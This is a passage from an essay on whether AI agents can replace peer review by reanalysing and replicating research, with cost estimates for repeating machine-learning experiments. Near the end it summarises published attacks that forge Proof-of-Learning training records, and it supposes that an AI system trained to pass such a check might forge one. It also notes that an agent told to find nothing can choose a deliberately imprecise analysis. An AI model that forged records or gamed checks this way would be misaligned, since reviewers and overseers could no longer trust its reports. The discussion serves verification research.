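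The two agents' estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present the conclusions as conflicting. In the second agent's units, the first agent's estimate is −0.0045, which falls within the second agent's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the first agent's result. An agent told to find nothing can succeed just by choosing a less precise analysis. Neither result would show whether vitamin D affects depression, because people who spend more time outdoors may have more vitamin D and be less depressed for other reasons.

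Agents can already carry out part of the proposal. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system from 2025 that tests a hypothesis by checking a series of its consequences. POPPER converts the p-value from each check into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. One standard conversion is

e = 1 / (2√p)

so a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1 and a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. Multiplying the e-values gives a running total of the evidence. If the hypothesis is false, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can therefore keep adding tests without the usual increase in false positives. Two checks with p-values of 0.01 would be enough, because 5 × 5 = 25. In a comparison with doctoral-level bioinformaticians, POPPER did about as well in a fraction of the time.

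This guarantee assumes that each consequence would fail to appear if the hypothesis were false. Confounding breaks that assumption. If home working makes people more satisfied, home workers should stay in their jobs longer. But they would also stay longer if they were already more contented, so this check could keep adding evidence for a false causal claim. In one of POPPER's errors, an agent found a statistical link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in a type of white blood cell, and wrongly took it as evidence of regulation.

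POPPER works only with existing databases. Fa and Culjak argue that agents also need to design new experiments that distinguish between explanations, and eventually to run them in automated laboratories. Agents can already design and run experiments in machine learning, where the experiment is itself a program, but they cannot yet run one that requires a company to send home a randomly chosen half of its employees.

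### Many analyses of the same data

Agents can make reanalysis much more thorough, and the results show that a successful reproduction may establish little. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, studied 324 papers that use natural experiments, such as a new law that affects some firms and not others. For each paper, Claude agents tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the original analysis with every combination of the defensible alternatives to its most important choices, typically 192 combinations.

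The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, only 25% of the alternative analyses had an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. For the claims that reproduced, the average was 41%, so even these failed in most of the defensible analyses. Across all claims, the direction of the effect matched the published one in 68% of analyses.

These figures don't mean that most of the claims are false. The agents found the original data for only eight papers and had to rebuild the data for the rest, sometimes from different sources. A real effect can also lose significance in an analysis that adds noise, and Gao and Xiao say that probably no study would survive every defensible analysis.

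For 16% of the claims, changing a single choice in the analysis could reduce the share of analyses in which the claim held from at least half to at most 10%. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome, a question of whether a measure captures the concept. Running both options reveals the disagreement, but someone who knows the subject has to judge which definition is better.

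In the study, an agent made some of these judgements, and it could exclude an option as invalid even when the paper itself had used it. Restoring the papers' own options raised the average share of supporting analyses from 23% to 26%, so these exclusions had little effect on the overall result, though they could still change the verdict on an individual paper.

Running more reanalyses does not remove a fault that they all share. If a second law changed at the same time and affected the same firms, all 192 analyses could show an effect that the first law did not cause.

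### Testing claims on new data

New data can expose chance findings and conclusions that don't generalise, which re-running an analysis cannot do. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replicate claims on new data, using 19 claims from SCORE that people had already tested this way. The set includes claims that failed, because an agent must also recognise when a result does not hold (Center for Open Science, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, 2026).

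The agent reads the paper, searches the web for suitable new data, plans the analysis, runs it and decides whether the claim replicated. For the later stages, it receives the data the human team used, regardless of what its own search found. A language model grades most stages from 0 to 100 by comparing the agent's work with the human records.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information from the paper | 63 | 61 | 67 |
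| Finding all the new data needed | 2 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Planning the analysis | 88 | 98 | 84 |
| Running the analysis | 88 | 96 | 96 |
| Interpreting the output | 76 | 88 | 93 |
| Reaching the same verdict as the human team | 13 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

All three models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The differences between stages are more informative than the totals. The agents ran analyses well but rarely found all the data, and o3 reached the wrong verdict on eight claims even though it ran almost everything correctly. Nguyen and colleagues give conflicting counts of how many claims replicated, but GPT-5's scores fit only a split of 14 that replicated and five that didn't. An agent that always answered "replicated" would have been right on 14 of the 19, almost as many as GPT-5.

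GPT-5's scores also imply that it correctly identified all five failed claims. Its four mistakes were on claims that had replicated, where it gave either the opposite verdict or an inconclusive one. This pattern would be good for a screening tool, but with only five failed claims, the true miss rate could be as high as 45%.

The high score for interpretation is consistent with the findings about misread results. In *ReplicatorBench*, interpretation mostly means checking the output against a rule the human team set in advance, such as requiring a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The agent does not have to decide whether the study's design supports the claim. The benchmark also contains only observational studies with data available online, so the agent never has to recruit participants or run an experiment.

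New data are easier to get in finance, because markets produce more every day. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies and fixed code tests them on three successive periods. The system can use the last period only once. One strategy had a Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with risk, of nearly 3 in each of the first two periods but 0.26 in the third. Re-running the first two tests would have reproduced the high ratios without revealing that they would not last.

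In Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher*, an agent re-tested nine published patterns in US share prices, and none survived on data from outside the original period. One had appeared to survive until a check found an error in how the agent had built the test. A failure on later data does not prove the original finding wrong, since investors who trade on a published pattern can make it disappear.

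Replicating a result on new data does not show which explanation of it is correct. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) had language models write several complete papers about each of a set of return patterns, each with a different theoretical explanation. If a pattern continued in later data, all the papers about it would replicate equally well. To choose between their explanations, someone would need to test a prediction on which they differ.

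### Faults that human reviewers miss

A defender of substitution can reply that human reviewers also let many of these faults through. The papers in Gao and Xiao's study had mostly been peer reviewed, yet their main claims held in only a quarter of defensible analyses on average. Their authors had not discussed 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claims, and the referees had not made them do so. Claims in journals on either of two well-known lists of leading business journals held in 8 percentage points more analyses than claims in other journals, so more selective review seems to help only a little, if it explains the difference at all.

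Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* describes how researchers compared 212 predictors of share returns from peer-reviewed journals with predictors that a computer had found by trying every possible combination. Both groups kept about half their predictive power on data outside the original sample. Years of expert scrutiny had apparently been no better than exhaustive search at picking predictors that would last.

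The human-only teams in the 2024 trial looked directly for mistakes and still missed about 78% of the known coding errors. But coding errors and fragile estimates differ from confounding and overstated conclusions. To measure how often referees miss confounding or overstated conclusions, researchers would first need to establish which papers have them, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did for errors in policy evaluations.

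The reply shows that human review is a low standard, but replication alone does not beat it at catching these faults. Re-running a study cannot expose confounding, so a referee who notices it in one paper out of ten still adds something. An AI critic that proposes objections and then tests them is a stronger substitute for human review. About half of the major objections in the Journal of Agent Research overturned a conclusion when tested, and many published papers are never tested this way.

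## The cost of repeating large experiments

The argument for substitution also assumes that re-running enough results is affordable. The costs are the agent's fees, the computing that the experiment needs, and the time of people who settle disputed cases. Agents' fees are often small and are falling quickly, but cheaper agents do little to reduce the other two costs.

### What the agent charges

Reading a paper's text is the cheapest check. At the prices Maier reports, the Journal of Agent Research paid less than four cents for each of its 1,408 AI reviews, but the reviews did not distinguish flawed drafts from corrected ones.

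Reanalysis costs more because the agent has to write and run code. Holtdirk and colleagues stopped each run at 100 messages or $5 in model fees, whichever came first, so five runs per study cost at most $25. By comparison, SCORE paid its human analysts $100 for each reanalysis, and reproducing a study at leading economics journals costs about $365. All 6,300 runs in the Holtdirk project, across three models and several prompts, cost at most $31,500.

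The $25 doesn't include the work people did first. For the 96 studies that SCORE's human analysts had not already covered, trained social scientists read the papers and wrote out each claim in plain language. A journal could ask authors to do this at submission, or have another agent do it, but then someone would have to check that the claim matched the paper.

Agents that rebuild machine learning experiments run for longer. In 2025, Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper cost about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for the AI grader. OpenAI's own use of agents suggests a similar price for a day's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), put the median researcher's agent use in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the average agent running time at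 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $420 per agent workday, or $53 an hour. This result is rough because it divides a median by an average and OpenAI does not pay list prices, but an agent that needs a full day to replicate a paper may cost as much as the $365 human check.

The same work should soon cost much less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a $25 reanalysis would cost under $3 after one year. But people tend to spend the savings on stronger models and longer runs. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the growth in use at list prices. A journal that always wanted the best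 available checker might not spend any less.

### What people charge for disputed cases

In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, re-implementation failed to match 455 of them. At $25 per paper, the agents would cost $25,000. If people then investigated every mismatch at $365 each, their work would cost about $166,000, or 87% of the total. The total is about half what people would charge to reproduce all 1,000 papers, but making the agents free would reduce it by only 13%.

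A more accurate agent would save more than a cheaper one, because it would leave fewer mismatches for people to investigate. If the number of mismatches fell from 455 to 200, the cost of investigating them would drop by $93,000. A stronger model that achieved this would be worth an extra $50 per paper.

### What the experiment costs

Most social science analyses run on an ordinary computer, so their computing cost is close to zero. Training a large AI model costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, cost $490 million, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A university with 1,000 of these chips would need 28 years to repeat the training.

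The largest runs are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has increased about fivefold each year since 2020. Its older study found that the cost of hardware and energy for a final training run had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. Keeping up with the newest results therefore becomes more expensive for a checker, even though a particular old experiment gets cheaper to repeat as chips improve.

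The final training run is only part of the research behind a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about $500 million of it going to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million that the Chinese company MiniMax spent over a year, and 12.3% of the $216 million that its competitor Z.ai spent.

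A repeat can skip most of that exploration, because someone can check that a recipe works by following it once or a few times. Checking that the recipe is *better* than the alternatives takes more work, because the checker has to run the alternatives too.

Denain and Wu convert computing into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the program achieves. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, this takes about 5,500 chip-hours and costs $11,000. Over the ranges that Denain and Wu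 use for utilisation and price, the cost runs from about $7,000 to $33,000.

Many machine learning papers include an ablation, which removes parts of a method one at a time to find out which ones matter. To repeat an ablation of five parts, the checker has to train six versions of the model, one complete and five with a part missing. At $11,000 per run, training each version once would cost $66,000, and training each three times would cost $198,000. An agent supervising one run might add $420 for a day's work, so even a free agent would reduce the bill by less than 4%.

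Agents can reduce the computing cost by writing more efficient code, as Schwartz and colleagues' workflow did for some economics papers. Raising utilisation from 15% to 35% would more than halve the cost of a training run. But companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run have usually done this already, and a checker who changes the code has to show that the change doesn't affect the result.

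| Check or experiment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AI review of a paper's text | $0.04 |
| AI reanalysis of a social science claim, five runs | at most $25 |
| Human reanalysis for SCORE, one analyst | $100 |
| Human reproduction at an economics journal | $365 |
| A frontier agent working for eight hours | $420 |
| Training the 7-billion-parameter model once | $11,000 |
| Ablation of five parts, three runs of each version | $198,000 |
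| Training Grok 4 once | $490 million |

### Why one repeat may not settle a claim

Training a model twice with different random seeds gives two slightly different scores. Suppose a paper claims that method A beats method B by one percentage point, and that scores for each method vary between runs with a standard deviation σ of one point. If a checker trains each method *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

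σ × √(2/n)

With one run of each method this is 1.41 points, and with three it is 0.82 points.

If A really is one point better, a single repeat will still put B level or ahead 24% of the time. If the two methods are equally good, a single repeat will favour A half the time and appear to confirm the claim. Running each method three times makes a true claim less likely to fail, with B ahead only 11% of the time. But a false claim still has an even chance of passing, because two equally good methods are equally likely to come out ahead however many times they are run.

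A checker can guard against this by requiring a statistically significant difference, but then three runs a side are far too few. Even if the checker knew σ exactly, they would detect a true one-point difference only 23% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

which comes to about 16 when *d* equals σ.

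| True difference, in run-to-run standard deviations | Runs of each method | Total cost at $11,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | $1,386,000 |
| 1 | 16 | $352,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $88,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $44,000 |

The last two rows understate the cost, since a checker with only a few runs can't estimate σ well and would need more. Even so, large effects are much cheaper to confirm than small ones. The entire $10 million budget for the Replication Engine's pilot would pay for 28 comparisons like the one in the second row. At the size of Grok 4, one such comparison would cost $15.7 billion, about three times OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2024.

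Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If the checker gives A and B the same starting weights and the same order of training data, some of the luck affects both methods equally and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, 8 pairs are enough instead of 16. The correlation depends on how different the methods are, and may be almost zero if they use different model designs.

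Selective reporting makes a repeat harder to interpret. If a researcher trains a model five times and publishes only the best score, re-running that seed would not expose the selection. A run with a new seed has a one-in-six chance of beating the published score, even if the checker copies the method perfectly. A lower score would look like a failed replication, although the paper's actual fault was reporting only the maximum. Asking the researcher for all five scores would reveal the problem without any new training.

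### Smaller repeats

The obvious way to save money is to repeat the experiment on a smaller scale, as Replica's one-hour limit often forced agents to do. Cutting the parameters and the training text to a tenth each reduces computing by a factor of 100. At that scale, the smaller version of the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $110 to train, and a comparison with 16 runs of each method would cost about $3,500.

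A small repeat tests the method only at the small size, so if the paper's claim concerns the full size, the checker has to extrapolate. Suppose a new method reduces a model's error rate by 4% with a thousandth of the original computing power and by 3% with a hundredth. If the benefit keeps shrinking by one percentage point for every tenfold increase, it will be 1% at full size.

That forecast is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because it equals 3 × 3% − 2 × 4% and so magnifies any error in them. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points, the forecast has a standard error of √(3² + 2²) × 0.5, or 1.8 points. The data would then be compatible with the method either usefully improving the full-size model or making it worse. More runs at the small sizes would reduce the standard error, but they would not test the assumption that the benefit shrinks at a steady rate.

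Repeating an experiment at a small scale can expose a bug that affects every size, or a method that does nothing, but it cannot detect an effect that appears only at full scale. The society of AI scientists mostly used small models, so it is unclear whether its findings hold for the models that companies sell.

### Checking saved models

If the authors release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, a checker can test it without retraining the model. Running the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of test questions and answers takes about 1/42,000 of the operations that training it took. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the test would cost under $3.

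This check is well worth doing. It would catch a misreported score, or an error in the scoring program if the checker used a separate one. But it doesn't repeat the training, so it would miss leaked test questions or a model trained by a different method from the one in the paper.

Testing one checkpoint many times does not show how much the score would vary with a new seed. If the checker compares a single checkpoint of method A with a single checkpoint of method B on a million questions, the result will show very precisely which of those two models is better, but it could still be wrong about which method is better. To compare the methods, the checker would need the authors to release checkpoints from several training runs, including the ones that went badly.

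### Re-running parts of the training

Researchers can also save checkpoints during training, along with a log of the data and settings used between them. A checker can then repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the checkpoints divide the run into 100 equal segments, repeating five of them takes about 5% of the compute of a full run.

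The authors have to plan for this before they start. Continuing a run requires the weights and the internal state of the training algorithm, which together take up around 14 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each checkpoint would take up about 98 gigabytes, and 100 checkpoints would take up nearly 10 terabytes. Storing that much is manageable for one model but expensive for every version in a large ablation.

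Segment checks are good at catching honest mistakes that affect the whole run. If a researcher submits code from a different experiment, as AI Scientist-v2 did, the first segment checked will probably fail to match. The checks are weaker when only a few segments are wrong. A random check of five out of 100 segments has a 68% chance of including a false one if 20 are false, but only a 5% chance if one is.

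*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a formal scheme for a model's owner to prove that they did the work of training it. The owner keeps checkpoints, the order of the data and the training settings. A verifier repeats selected steps, concentrating on those that changed the weights most, and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

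The verifier must allow some tolerance when comparing results, because different chips round numbers differently and the small discrepancies grow during training. Attackers can exploit this. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues constructed false records that passed verification and took less work than the real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, described further attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). One makes every recorded step so small that it falls within the tolerance, whether or not the training happened. Another adds a few large, genuine steps so that the verifier checks those instead of the false ones.

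Tightening the tolerance would make the first attack harder, but it would also reject more genuine records from people with different hardware. Choosing segments at random would defeat the second attack, at least when many steps are false. These attacks matter less for a journal than in a dispute over who owns a valuable model, because few authors would forge a training record, although an AI system trained to pass the check might.

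Even a perfect match shows only that the recorded training produced the recorded weights. It does not show that the authors set up the competing method as well as their own, or that they logged all their runs and not just the best. Entering every run in an unalterable log when it starts would prevent selective logging, but it would not ensure a fair comparison with the competing method.

### Random audits

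A journal could instead pay for full repeats of a random sample. Suppose it publishes 1,000 results, 20 of them false, and re-runs 10%. If a re-run always exposes a false result, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

On average, the journal will find only two of the 20 and miss the other 18. To have the same 88% chance of finding *all* 20, it would have to re-run 99.4% of the results.

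Real repeats are less decisive. If a repeat exposes a false result only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one drops to 81% and the expected number found to 1.6. If 5% of sound results also fail because of noise or the agent's mistakes, the audit will produce about five false alarms.

Audits are better for measuring the error rate, but 100 audits give only a rough estimate. If two results turn out to be false, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or 2 to 70 false results among the 1,000. An editor could conclude that most of the journal's results are sound but could not tell which ones.

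Aiming the audits at suspicious papers would find more errors. If a cheap reading of the code and logs could pick out 100 papers that included half of the false results, re-running those papers' experiments would expose ten false results instead of two. The journal should still choose some papers at random, because the reading will miss some errors and only a random sample can reveal how many.

Cost can also bias the sample. If the draw selects a $352,000 comparison, an auditor with a limited budget will be tempted to skip it and audit ten cheaper papers instead. Researchers who run large experiments would soon learn that nobody audits their work. A journal could avoid this by deciding in advance how to handle experiments it can't afford to repeat. For example, it could check only segments of the training and publish that limitation.

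### Who is able to repeat the work

Money doesn't help a checker who lacks the materials. Holtdirk and colleagues began with 251 suitable studies and had to drop 61 (24%) because the data were missing or private, even though SCORE had already spent years collecting data.

An outside group usually can't repeat an AI company's training run, even if it has the chips, because the company has not released the training data or the code. If an experiment used a model that is available only through the company's service, nobody outside the company can repeat it after the company withdraws that version, however small the experiment was.

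Companies sometimes give outsiders access to internal evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, assessed whether AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see.

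A company could let an outside agent run inside its systems and send out only a verdict. This would protect the data and avoid moving huge files. But the company would control the computers, the files and possibly the model behind the agent, so outsiders would need a way to confirm that the agent had tested the real experiment. A check by the company's own staff or agents costs even less and can improve the research, but it gives outsiders no independent evidence.

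Researchers can check some results without access to the system that produced them. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. Other mathematicians could check the arguments without rerunning the model. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Reading the proof is a much better way to find that error than rerunning the model.

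Laboratory experiments add the cost of instruments and materials. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but students must still help when a rack jams or a sample spills. Another group would need similar equipment to repeat the lab's work.

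Repeating the experiment might not have answered the most important criticism of that laboratory. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials. Outside scientists examined the evidence in the paper and questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The researchers later corrected the paper. A second set of robots following the same recipes could have produced the same powders without settling either question.

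### Paying for a repeat or a reader

Paying experts to read a paper closely costs much less than running a large experiment. Falck and colleagues paid experts with doctoral-level training £150 to read a paper and rank three or six attempts to replicate one of its figures, using the agents' code and records. Bonuses of £125 after the fifth and eighth tasks raised the average to about £181 per task for someone who completed eight. The experts often disagreed, so a journal might want several, but five would cost about £900, far less than training the 7-billion-parameter model once.

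One way to compare the two is by the cost of each false claim they expose. If a share *p* of claims is false, and a check costs *c* and exposes a share *s* of the false ones, then

cost per false claim exposed = c / (p × s)

Suppose 10% of claims are false and a $365 human reading exposes one false claim in five. Human reading then costs about $18,000 per false claim exposed. A $25 reanalysis by an equally effective agent would cost $1,250 per false claim exposed. For a study like the home-working survey, it makes sense to run the agent first and give its results to the human reader.

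For the comparison of two training methods, a human reader should check the paper before the experiment is repeated. Even if 32 training runs exposed 80% of false claims, four times as many as the reader would, they would cost $4.4 million per false claim exposed. The reader might notice that the authors tuned only their own method, that test questions could have entered the training data, or that the paper reports a single run. Any of these could make the repeat unnecessary or change what it should test.

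The repeat can still be worth buying when a lot depends on the answer. If a company would waste $50 million by building its next model around a false claim, and the claim has a 10% chance of being false, a repeat with an 80% chance of exposing a false claim saves $4 million on average, more than ten times its price of $352,000. Few journals lose close to $50 million when they publish a false result, and the researchers who later waste time on that result do not pay the journal to repeat experiments before publication.
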